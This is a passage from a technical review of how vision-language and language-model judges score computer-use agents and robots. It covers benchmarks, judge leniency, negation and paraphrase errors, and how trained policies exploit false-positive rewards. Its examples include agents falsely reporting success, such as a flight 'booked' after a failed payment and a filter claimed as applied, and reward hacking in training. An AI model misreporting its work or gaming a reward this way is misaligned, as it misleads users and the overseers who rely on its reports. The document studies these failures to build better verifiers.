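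The verdicts were still useful for choosing training data. Pan and colleagues ran an agent on 80 iPhone tasks, kept the steps that their judge rated helpful, and trained the agent to imitate them. On 52 other tasks, the agent's successes rose from 8 to 14. Training on all the steps, without the judge, gave 11 successes. In a similar Android experiment, successes rose from 15 to 26 out of 96, compared with about 19 without the judge.

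### A booking that did not go through

Computer tasks are in one way easier to judge than robot tasks, because prices, dates and file names appear as exact text and the judge doesn't have to estimate positions from a camera image. The judge can also read a web page's accessibility tree, a structured list of the text and controls on the page. But the evidence it needs may have appeared many screens earlier, or may never appear on screen.

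Suppose the request is "book the cheapest direct flight from Seattle to Boston on 3 June", and the record of the attempt includes these steps:

| Step | Action | Screen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Selects "direct" and sorts by price | The cheapest flight costs $189 |
| 8 | Chooses that flight | Extras page, with $24 travel insurance already ticked |
| 9 | Clicks "continue" | Passenger details |
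| 14 | Clicks "pay" | The payment form, with "card number not valid" in small red type |
| End | Sends a closing message | "Your flight is booked. The total was $189." |

A judge that relies on the actions and the message will find a search, a choice, a payment and a confirmation in the right order, and may output "success". But the last screenshot shows no booking reference, and the form still needs a valid card number. A judge that first works out what a completed booking would look like is more likely to detect the missing reference.

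If the payment had gone through, the last screen would have shown a booking reference, but the agent would also have bought insurance that nobody requested. A judge that receives only the last five screenshots would miss the ticked box. Other evidence may not appear in any screenshot. A document can look correct on screen even though the agent never saved it, and a confirmation page doesn't show everything the airline's database recorded.

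### Judges and rules compared with human experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested how well judges cope with such problems, using 1,302 attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks. Experts labelled each attempt for success, unintended side effects and repetitive loops. For a sample of attempts labelled by two annotators each, the success labels agreed 89 per cent of the time.

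None of the 12 judges reached 70 per cent precision, so more than 30 per cent of the attempts each judge accepted were failures. The best, GPT-4o with the accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8 per cent and a recall of 83.1 per cent. The benchmarks' own rules had a higher precision, 83.8 per cent, but recognised only 55.9 per cent of successes. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that gave the same answer.

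These errors affect comparisons between agents. The table shows success rates on WebArena according to each method.

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

For every agent, the judge's scores were too high and the rules' scores were too low. Both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead by nine percentage points.

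Some of the judge's errors resembled the failed booking. In one task, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the attempt as successful. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge described it as purchased. Side effects were even harder to detect. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported one, it was right only about 7 per cent of the time.

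The experts may have been too generous in their labelling. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, re-examined 30 attempts that the experts had labelled as successes and judged 8 to be failures. If they are right, the judges' true precision could be even lower.

### Agreement bias

In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call the tendency of multimodal models to approve flawed behaviour "agreement bias". They asked various models to judge about 1,300 attempts at web and desktop tasks, and compared the verdicts with the benchmarks' scripted checks after correcting faults in some of the scripts. Several models recognised more than 90 per cent of the successes but only about half of the failures.

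Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor rewording the prompt in 28 ways removed the bias. A majority vote over repeated answers helped little. If a model is more likely to approve a particular failure than to reject it, repeating the question will usually produce a majority for the wrong answer.

Their remedy, self-grounded verification, has two steps. The model first describes what a good attempt would involve, given only the request and the opening screenshot. It then judges the whole attempt with that description in its prompt. The model writes the description before it receives the agent's actions, so it can't tailor the description to fit them.

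| Judge | Failures caught: direct question | Failures caught: two steps | Successes accepted: direct question | Successes accepted: two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

The judges caught many more failures but also rejected slightly more successes. Some of these rejections were reasonable. When the task is to buy the cheapest product of some kind, a scripted check may accept an agent that bought the first search result and happened to be right. The two-step judge rejected such an attempt because the agent had never compared prices.

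Andrade and colleagues also gave an agent the judge's feedback while it was working. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks that involve images, the agent's success rate was 45 per cent without a judge, 46 per cent with an ordinary judge and 54 per cent with the two-step judge. On the desktop benchmark OSWorld, the figures were 22, 24 and 27 per cent. The agent received this feedback in its prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what the agent would learn from training with the verdicts as rewards.

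### Stronger judges in 2026

Newer models are better judges, but they still tend to accept unfinished work. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 models judged 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged 89.7 per cent of the attempts correctly. On 284 especially difficult attempts, its accuracy fell to 69.7 per cent, about what a judge would get by always answering "failure". Across all the models, two thirds of the errors were incomplete tasks judged complete.

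Sun and colleagues then removed the agent's written thoughts and actions from what the judges received, which lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average and changed 23 per cent of the verdicts. Changing which of the latest screenshots the judges received moved accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, which would explain why a confident closing message can mislead them. But the judges always had some screenshots, so the experiment doesn't show that they could do without any. Misleading text can't fully explain the judges' leniency, because Andrade and colleagues found the same leniency in judges that received none of the agent's writing.

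Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft designed a judge, the Universal Verifier, to compare the agent's claims with the screen. It works in several stages:

1. A language model writes a list of separate criteria from the request alone.
2. A VLM rates how relevant every screenshot is to each criterion, and the system selects the most relevant ones. An important screen near the beginning therefore has the same chance of selection as the last one.
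3. The model scores the criteria. If the screen contradicts the agent's account, the screen takes precedence.
4. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody requested. In one case, the user only wanted to compare delivery times for a car part, and the agent put the part in a shopping cart.
5. The model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. It reports this separately from how well the agent worked, because a sold-out product can defeat a competent agent.

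Researchers compared the Universal Verifier with the judge from WebVoyager, an older web benchmark, on 140 attempts labelled at Microsoft and 106 labelled by outside annotators.

| Judge | Failures accepted: Microsoft labels | Failures accepted: outside labels | Successes rejected: Microsoft labels | Successes rejected: outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
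| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 28% | 44% | 18% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

Rosset and colleagues credit the design for the improvement, but replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 already removed much of the older judge's leniency. The outside labels probably better indicate how well the Universal Verifier would judge new tasks, because its developers refined it using the Microsoft labels. The verifier is also so strict that an agent would get no reward for almost a third of its successes.

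The Universal Verifier is expensive to run, since a typical attempt with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls. Sun and colleagues estimated that even a simpler judge using Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $4,000 for a short training run with 51,200 attempts. They therefore trained a smaller open model, OS-Shepherd-9B, on verdicts that several strong judges agreed on. Using this model as the judge would cut the cost to about $68. On the difficult attempts, training raised the share of failures it caught from 14 to 58 per cent, but lowered the share of successes it accepted from 98 to 66 per cent.

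### Inspecting the computer after the agent has finished

Screenshots cannot show a setting that the agent never opened. One solution is to write a program that reads the files or the database directly. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a set of software environments with such programs, the reward is the fraction of checks that pass. However, a person or an automated system has to write the checks for each task.

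Another solution is to let the judge use the computer. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) introduces VAGEN, a judge that can interact with the applications after the agent stops. According to *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), these inspections raised accuracy on a version of OSWorld from 84.7 to 92.9 per cent. The result depends heavily on the model. When *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ran VAGEN with a four-billion-parameter model, VAGEN agreed with OSWorld's scripts only 65 per cent of the time.

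Wang and colleagues' own system divides the work between two models. The judge lists conditions for success and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any are unresolved and none are violated, a second model, the probe, looks for the missing evidence on the live computer. For example, one task was to disable a presentation program's Presenter Console. The screenshots didn't show the setting, but the judge specified which menu to open, and the probe found it in two steps. When an untrained judge named the condition but not the menu, the probe stopped after nine steps without finding the setting.

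They trained the judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched OSWorld's scripts and discouraging unnecessary use of the probe. It agreed with the scripts 74 per cent of the time without the probe and 82 per cent of the time when it could use the probe twice.

### Agents trained on the verdicts

A judge can agree well with labels and still be a poor reward, so the most direct test is to train an agent on the judge's verdicts and measure its success without the judge. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026) did this in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, using a judge that received only the request and the final screenshot. The agent's closing message can't mislead such a judge, but the judge also misses anything that happened on an earlier screen.

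They trained separate agents for Linux, Windows and macOS and tested them on public benchmarks, using success labels that the agents never received. Training on the judge's plain verdicts raised the success rate from 28.3 to 41.8 per cent on OSWorld, from 33.1 to 35.7 per cent on the Windows benchmark and from 8.4 to 14.9 per cent on the macOS benchmark. The OSWorld gain is surprisingly large, because in a preliminary test on Linux the judge had missed about half of the successes and accepted a quarter of the failures.

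Adjusting the rewards for the judge's known error rates raised the figures further, to 43.2, 44.2 and 20.3 per cent. The adjustment subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another. As Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge, this should make no difference to the learning algorithm on average, although it can affect how stable training is. They report only one figure per setup, so some of the extra gain may be chance variation between runs.

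Wang and colleagues compared different judges as rewards for the same agent. They trained it on 206 single-application OSWorld tasks and held back 74 that involve several applications. OSWorld's scripts then checked the results. The table counts a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of four attempts.

| Source of reward | All 280 tasks | 74 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (agent before training) | 123 | 13 |
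| ZeroGUI, a judge that uses only screenshots | 127 | 15 |
| VeriCUA's design, with an untrained judge | 128 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, with the trained judge | 132 | 17 |

All three judges improved the agent, and the most accurate one helped most, but the trained judge's lead over the untrained one was only four tasks. During the agent's training, the trained judge disagreed with the scripts on 18.6 per cent of attempts but missed only 4.6 per cent of successes, so at least three quarters of the disagreements were failures that it accepted as successes.

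The trained judge had also learned from OSWorld's scripts, and most software has no such scripts. On a web benchmark it hadn't trained on, it agreed with the scripted checks 63 per cent of the time.

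## How these models misread instructions and scenes

A reward model can give a wrong score because it misreads the instruction or the scene. Both are grounding errors, in which the model connects the words to the video incorrectly. A model can also connect every word correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour because the instruction left out something the person cares about. An engineer can often tell which problem it is by changing one thing at a time.

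| Source of the error | Example for the mug task | A test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The words | "Don't put the mug under the machine" scores as high as the original command | Keep the video and change the instruction |
| The scene | A mug held above the tray counts as placed | Keep the instruction and change the camera, or supply exact positions |
| Missing information | The mug is in place, but the robot spilled its contents on the way | Add the requirement to the instruction |

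### Similar words with different meanings

"Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word but require different outcomes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to illustrate how CLIP-style rewards can depend more on the words instructions share than on the outcomes they require.

A very simple text encoder shows how this can arise. Suppose the vector for a sentence is the sum of its words' vectors, and every word has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. A sentence of four different words then has a vector of length 2. The two pill instructions share three words, so their cosine similarity is

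3 / (2 × 2) = 0.75

"Swallow the crimson tablet" means almost the same as "take the red pill", but the phrases share only the word "the", so their similarity measured by word overlap is 0.25. Real encoders reduce this problem by giving synonyms similar vectors, but it can still affect behaviour. In Zheng and colleagues' NetHack experiment, agents rewarded for messages with words like those in the goal behaved almost identically under two opposite goals.

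### Reversed, reordered and shortened tasks

Huang and colleagues tested whether such rewards fall when a video no longer matches its instruction. They first fine-tuned CLIP and a video version, X-CLIP, on matching videos and instructions from three games. They had about 80,000 pairs from Crafter and MiniGrid, and about 300 from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to fetch a key and escape. Then they altered correct pairs in four ways:

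| Change | Equivalent for the mug task |
|---|---|
| Reverse the video | The mug moves away from the machine |
| Negate the instruction | "Do not put the mug under the machine" |
| Join two tasks and swap their order in the video or the text | The instruction is to rinse the mug and then place it, but the robot places it first |
| Join two tasks and cut one from the video or the text | The instruction has two steps, but the video shows only one |

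The altered pairs still got high similarity scores. On ordinary test pairs, one of the CLIP versions had seemed very accurate, with 98 per cent precision and 97 per cent recall in Crafter. A wrong pair in an ordinary test usually shows a different task, so a model can probably reject it just by recognising objects and actions. The altered pairs contain the right objects and actions, so they are a harder test.

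A high score in this test can be correct. If the video shows both steps and the instruction mentions only one, the robot has done what the instruction asked. Swapping the order of the steps matters only when the instruction requires a particular order.

Some video encoders cannot detect a change of order at all. A common way to use CLIP on video is to average the vectors of n frames:

v = (1/n) [E(frame 1) + E(frame 2) + … + E(frame n)]

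Playing the frames backwards gives the same average, so a drawer closing gets the same reward as a drawer opening. Encoders designed for video can do better, but how well they distinguish a video from its reverse varies greatly. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared the vectors of normal and reversed videos. On one dataset, their cosine similarity was 0.85 for VideoPrism, which uses contrastive learning, and 0.41 for V-JEPA 2, which learns to predict missing parts of a video's representation.

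Generative VLMs have trouble with the direction of time too. *ArrowGEV* (2026) found that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model asked to find events such as "opening a door" often located them in reversed videos, where the door was closing. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) reduced the problem by rewarding a model for interpreting forward and reversed videos differently. Accuracy on their test of time direction rose by more than 20 per cent in the best case.

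People also make this mistake when a reversed clip looks plausible. In an experiment described in *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), people judged 39 per cent of reversed clips to be running forwards. A reward model's task is easier in one respect, because the instruction specifies which direction counts as success.

Robometer's developers trained it on rewound videos, which should help with reversals. But Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that real setbacks don't look like rewound successes. A mug that slips off a shelf falls under gravity instead of moving back along the gripper's path. In their tests, a version of Robo-Dopamine that compares the scene before and after a change detected fewer than half of such falls.

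### Negation

CLIP's training teaches it to link words to things in the picture, so it can match "no dog" to a picture of a dog. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested this by giving CLIP-type models an image and four descriptions, one of them correct. On one image collection, the original CLIP chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when the correct description named something as present, but 3 per cent of the time when it named something as absent. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

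CLIP did worse than guessing because it favored wrong answers that named a visible object. For a photograph of a dog, "this image does not include a dog" can score higher than the correct "this image does not include a cat". A CLIP reward for "no mug on the tray" could therefore be highest when a mug is on the tray. Enlarging the model from 86 million to 632 million parameters did not help, but fine-tuning it on millions of synthetic captions with negation did.

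Researchers disagree about how much information CLIP-type vectors contain about negation. *Learning to Detect Cross-Modal Negation* (2026) found no clear boundary between negated and ordinary statements in typical vectors, so accuracy stayed close to chance. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that CLIP's text encoder does represent negation, but too weakly to have much effect. Shifting the encoder's internal vectors in the direction associated with negation made the model respond to negation without retraining. The researchers have not yet extended this method to sentences with several interacting objects and actions, which are common in robot instructions.

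Generative VLMs handle negation better than CLIP but still lose a lot of accuracy on negated questions. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) turned 7,379 questions about images into negative two-choice questions, such as "Who did not write this book?" Across 20 VLMs, accuracy was on average 29.7 percentage points lower than on the original questions. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2 to 72.7 per cent. People scored 89 per cent on a sample of 100 questions, and most of their errors were on questions that required specialist knowledge.

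In some model families, accuracy on the negative questions first fell with size and then rose. A simple formula shows why. Let a be the probability that a model answers the original question correctly, and q the probability that it treats the negative question as if the word "not" were missing. Its accuracy on the negative question is

(1 − q)a + q(1 − a)

Here a is the probability that a model correctly answers the question as it reads it, and q is the probability that it misreads the question. A small model with a = 0.6 and q = 0.9 scores 42 per cent. A larger model with a = 0.9 and the same q scores only 18 per cent, because it more reliably answers the wrong question. If q then falls to 0.1, accuracy rises to 82 per cent. An engineer who replaces a small reward model with a medium-sized one could therefore get worse results on instructions such as "don't touch the glass".

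Zhang, Su and colleagues suggest that one cause is a lack of examples of negation, since only 1.1 per cent of the conversations used to fine-tune one typical VLM contain "not". But models may also fail to use what they have learned. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that two language models had internal components that processed negation correctly, but later layers relied on simple shortcuts. Disabling the parts that produced the shortcuts greatly improved the answers. Most generative VLMs contain a language model, so some of their errors may have the same cause, although this experiment used only text.

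### Paraphrase

Two instructions with the same meaning should give the same reward for the same attempt. If g and g′ are the two wordings and τ is the trajectory, then

r̂(τ, g) = r̂(τ, g′)

If a model scores the same trajectory differently when the instruction is paraphrased, at least one of the scores is wrong. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested for this using 2,390 real robot trajectories with known progress scores and 21,673 checked paraphrases, about nine per trajectory. The paraphrases changed the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or the way the instruction expressed the action and goal.

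Just rewording the instruction could change a model's rating of the same attempt from failure to success. The problem was widespread in both commercial and open VLMs, and it grew as the wording moved further from the original. Using larger models or explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Models trained specifically to produce rewards for robots were much more stable, presumably because their training tied instructions to what happened in the videos.

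Stability across paraphrases is useful only together with accuracy, since a model that gave every attempt full marks would pass any paraphrase test. Which phrases mean the same is also partly a matter of convention. When Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to check RoboReward's labels, they prompted it to allow "towel", "cloth" and "rag" as names for the same surface if its colour and position matched, but not to treat toy cheese as a slice of sandwich.

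### Mistaking an attempt for a success

In robot videos, a gripper that closes on a handle usually goes on to open the drawer. A model can exploit this regularity by judging the robot's movement and paying little attention to the drawer. Lee and colleagues found examples in the scores of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5:

- **Closed drawer.** The robot failed to grasp the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave the attempt 5 out of 5.
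- **Open drawer.** The robot pulled the drawer open, and the model gave it 2.
- **Toy monkey.** The task was to move the toy onto a yellow towel. The gripper was still holding it above the towel at the end, and the model gave the attempt 5.

Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe each video in detail. It named the objects correctly but got the decisive events wrong. For the closed drawer, it described a secure grasp and a pull. For the open one, its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. For the monkey, it described the toy being placed on the towel. Lee and colleagues suspect that the model filled in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. These descriptions came from separate queries, so they don't prove that the same mistakes produced the scores.

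One way to keep a model from judging a task complete too early is to state the final condition explicitly. For covering a pot, Gumbsch and colleagues used a prompt that rules out success while the gripper still holds the lid. Another way is to give the model images for comparison. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) tested a VLM on 20 images of a robot opening a faucet. In the ten failures, the arm was in almost the same position as in a successful attempt, but the faucet was untouched. Adding the first and last frames of an expert's attempt to the prompt made the VLM much more accurate. However, the test was small and covered only one task, and the method requires someone to supply the expert attempt.

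A single image can also look like success when the robot has failed. If the gripper is empty, the robot may have placed the mug, dropped it or never picked it up. *VLM-DEWM* (2026) compared its system for factory robots with VLMs that received only the current image. When an object slipped out of the gripper on the way, those VLMs consistently mistook the drop for a successful placement and moved on to the next step.

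Earlier frames help resolve such cases. *WorldGym* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge attempts at putting objects in a basket. GPT-4o was right 71 per cent of the time on simulator videos from one set of tasks when it saw only the first and last frames. It was significantly more accurate when it saw the whole video.

### Wrong objects, hidden objects and unfamiliar images

A judge can also accept the wrong object because of its prompt. In *WorldGym*, the videos had such low resolution that GPT-4o could not always identify what the robot was holding, so the researchers told it to ignore the object's identity where necessary. If the task was to put a particular object in the basket, any object in the basket would count. This keeps GPT-4o from rejecting successes it can't verify, but a policy trained on those verdicts would get the same reward for the wrong object as for the right one.

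Similar poses cause the same kind of confusion without any such instruction. For example, CLIP could not tell a humanoid with crossed arms from one that was just standing.

When something blocks the camera, success and failure can produce the same image, so a model should report that it can't tell which occurred. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested whether evaluators do this by showing them the same robot attempt from cameras that did and didn't capture the decisive evidence. None of the 27 evaluators signalled when the decisive view was missing. A model could learn to do so, and they mention that ProgressLM can answer that progress is impossible to judge. After getting that answer, an engineer could use a second camera or discard the attempt.

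An unfamiliar camera angle can make a model less accurate even when everything is visible. In the MARVL experiments, CLIP grouped robot images by viewpoint more than by task. The accuracy of generative models also varies a lot between recordings from different laboratories. On RoboReward's scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5's average error was 0.28 on one dataset and 1.37 on another, while Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.28 to 1.79. The datasets differ in robots and tasks as well as cameras, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from the viewpoint.

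Abstract graphics are even less like the photographs in a model's training data. MiniGrid shows the world as coloured squares, triangles and other simple shapes. After fine-tuning, the CLIP version that had reached 98 per cent precision in Crafter reached 73 per cent in MiniGrid. Huang and colleagues blame the graphics for the many successes that went unrewarded while agents were learning in MiniGrid.

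*GridWM-Judge*, a benchmark built on six MiniGrid environments, starts from the observation that VLM judges change their verdicts when the wording, the order of the evidence or the drawing style changes. The paper suggests that the judges often can't keep track of how each action changes the state. If so, better graphics would solve only part of the problem.

### Which errors newer models still make

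Newer general models do not always score robots more accurately than older ones. The table shows the average errors in Lee and colleagues' results for older and newer models from the same families. Lower numbers are better.

| Older and newer model | Whole benchmark: older | Whole benchmark: newer | RoboArena: older | RoboArena: newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.607 | 1.032 | 1.443 | 0.929 |
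| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.943 | 0.917 | 1.190 | 1.058 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.902 | 0.851 | 0.936 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | 0.811 | 0.887 | 1.028 | 0.973 |

The small open model improved greatly. The large commercial models changed less, and two of their six figures got worse. Gemini 3 Pro made larger errors than its predecessor on the RoboArena videos.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Liang, Lin and colleagues' tests from November 2026 include later models. The best evaluators' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones for training data. Scores during an attempt were less reliable, because in most models they followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. Later models also still make mistakes about destinations. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both gave credit for placing an object in the wrong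 basket.

Models have become much better at recognizing simple spatial relations. By 2024, the best generative model had almost solved Kamath and colleagues' tests with pairs of household objects. But it is easier to recognize that a mug is under a table in a photograph than to notice that a mug in a video stops just short of a tray. Progress on negation is harder to judge because the models tested in *NegVQA* date from 2024 or earlier. Many models were still sensitive to paraphrase in September 2026.

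### When the instruction leaves something out

Perfect language understanding and perfect vision would not solve the problem of incomplete instructions. Suppose Ana and Ben both tell a robot to "put the mug under the coffee machine". Ana only wants the mug on the tray, while Ben also wants its handle facing outwards. If f_A and f_B are the tests that represent what they want, some state s has the mug in place with its handle facing inwards:

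f_A(s) = 1 and f_B(s) = 0

The reward r̂(s, g) depends only on the state s and the instruction g, and both people give the same instruction. The reward must therefore be wrong for one of them, even if the model recognises exactly where the handle is.

Ordinary instructions often leave details unstated. "Left of the machine" could mean left from the robot's position or from the camera's. Lee and colleagues needed a rule to settle this, so they used the robot's base as the reference point if it was visible and the camera otherwise. Huang and colleagues give the example "tidy the room before leaving", which includes several smaller tasks without naming them. A model has to infer what counts as tidy, and if its standard is too lenient, a policy can earn reward for leaving the room untidy.

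Errors of perception and errors caused by a missing requirement need different remedies. A model might reward a robot that spilled coffee while moving a mug. Another camera could help if the spill was out of view, but not if the model recognised the spill and the instruction only mentioned where to put the mug. Giving the model an exact written account of the scene separates the two cases, because any error that remains comes from the instruction or from how the model interpreted it.

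Rocamonde and colleagues expected better models to fix many of the errors they found in CLIP, but not this one. They argue that the risk is greater for more complex tasks, because their goals are hard to express in one prompt. They recommend using a VLM that can discuss the task with the user, and independently monitoring whether the trained agent acts as intended.

They did not test either recommendation, but Text2Reward offers some evidence that dialogue helps, since one comment from a user was enough to correct the four-legged robot that lay down on its back. The user noticed the missing requirement only after watching the result, so questions asked before training might not have uncovered it.

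Monitoring can catch violations of unstated requirements if the monitor has information that the reward model lacked. Ben would immediately notice an inward-facing handle, but a second VLM with the same instruction would also have no reason to object to it.

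## What a policy learns from a reward that is sometimes wrong

A reward model can do well on recorded attempts and still fail as a reward, because training changes which attempts the policy makes. The policy produces more of whatever earns reward, including behaviour that the model wrongly accepts, which may have been rare or absent in the test set.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of language models trained against automatic checks, uses a standard formula that shows the effect. It applies when training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy is then

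π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀(y | x) is the starting policy's probability of doing y in situation x, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot arm initially puts the mug on the tray in 1 per cent of attempts and just in front of it in 4 per cent. The reward model gives both outcomes a 1 and everything else a 0, so it scores 96 per cent of these attempts correctly. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of every rewarded outcome by about 22,000. Nearly all attempts then earn a reward, but 80 per cent of them leave the mug in front of the tray. If the reward model scored the wrong position slightly higher, at 1.1, only about 8 per cent of attempts would end with the mug on the tray.

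Real training takes small steps, often with little or no penalty, and one network handles many tasks. Under these conditions, *Wrong the Same Way* found more hacking when the same shortcut worked on more prompts. Giving each prompt its own copy of the model removed the effect. A robot policy trained on many tasks might learn a shortcut in the same way, for example if its reward model accepts a hovering gripper in all of them.

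Gumbsch and colleagues show an extreme case in simulation. A VLM judged at every step whether a robot had put a nut on a peg, and the policy was trained only on those judgments. Over five training runs, the measured reward rose while true success stayed at zero. On clips from three expert demonstrations, the VLM had wrongly accepted 5.3 per cent of the unfinished attempts but correctly accepted only 0.6 per cent of the finished ones, so a policy could get more reward from some failures than from success.

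### The argument that false positives do more harm

Suppose the arm places the mug correctly in 5 per cent of attempts, and the reward model misses 30 per cent of successes. Trying to place the mug then earns an average reward of 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 per attempt. If the arm can easily reach a pose that the model wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the time, that pose earns an average of 0.1, and training favours it. Missed successes alone would have lowered the reward for trying to place the mug without raising the reward for anything else.

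Huang and colleagues formalize this intuition as a theorem. They assume that the true reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and that every successful route must include the steps named in a list of written instructions. They add the VLM's reward to the true one, and it acts as an estimate h(s) of V*(s), the discounted reward that the best policy would collect from state s. A false positive makes h(s) too high, and a false negative makes it too low.

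Earlier work on such estimates splits a policy's shortfall into an error from imperfect training and a bias from the estimate itself. The bias is at most

(1 − m)γ × { E_best[ Σ (mγ)ᵗ⁻¹ (V*(sₜ) − h(sₜ)) ] + E_π[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (h(sₜ) − Ṽ(sₜ)) ] }

where m, between 0 and 1, reduces the estimate's influence, and Ṽ is the best achievable value once the estimate is part of the reward. The first sum measures underpayment along the best policy's path. The second measures overpayment along the trained policy's own path. Training can't change the best policy's path, but it can steer the trained policy towards overpaid states, which makes the second sum grow. Huang and colleagues conclude that false negatives leave the bias bounded, while false positives can increase it without limit.

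The conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. If h never exceeds 1, the second sum can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99, which is a very loose limit but still a limit. The proof for false negatives also requires h at each state to be no higher than the reward for the best next step plus the discounted h after it, which a low estimate doesn't guarantee. A false negative can break this condition too, for instance when h is correct at one state and zero at the next. A larger upper bound also doesn't prove that a particular policy will do worse. The theory gives a good reason to worry about rewards that are too high, but the size of the problem has to be measured in experiments.

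### Random errors and repeatable errors

Research on language models gives some reason to doubt the asymmetry. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that a common training method subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward, so J alone scales the learning signal. J is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates, so a checker with 20 per cent false positives and 5 per cent false negatives has a J of 0.75, as does one with the rates swapped.

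*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, with errors introduced at random, on a model learning to write code. The best unit-test score during training was 0.878 with 50 per cent false positives and 5 per cent false negatives, and 0.896 with the rates swapped. The paper concludes that such differences don't show that avoiding one kind of error is generally better than avoiding the other. Nearly every combination had only one training run. With both rates at 50 per cent, the best score was 0.781. A checker with those error rates gives no information about whether code is correct, and much of that score must therefore have come from something other than its verdicts.

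These experiments redraw the errors on every attempt, so the policy has no consistent error to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that the faults in real test suites are persistent. A wrong program that passes a faulty test once will pass it again. The paper cites an audit of two public coding benchmarks in which 25 to 28.5 per cent of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

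A vision–language model's reward errors tend to repeat. If the model wrongly rewards a pose seen from a fixed camera, it will usually do so again, so a policy can learn to return to that pose. False positives should therefore be most harmful, relative to false negatives, when they are repeatable and easier to reach than the goal.

### Training in three games

Huang and colleagues trained agents in Montezuma's Revenge, MiniGrid and Crafter with two CLIP-style rewards. Pixl2R compares the latest frame with the current instruction. ELLM−, a variant of Du and colleagues' ELLM, compares recent changes in the agent's trajectory with preset instructions. The agent earns rewards for each instruction until they total 2.0, then moves to the next one. It can therefore move on without completing an instruction if it collects enough rewards for partial matches.

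The baseline was DEIR, an exploration bonus that rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar observations and ignores the instructions. All agents also received the game's own sparse reward. The scores combine success rates on the subtasks, and higher is better.

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma's Revenge | MiniGrid | Crafter | Average difference from DEIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
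| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| ELLM− | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 | −38% |
| ELLM− and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 | −27% |

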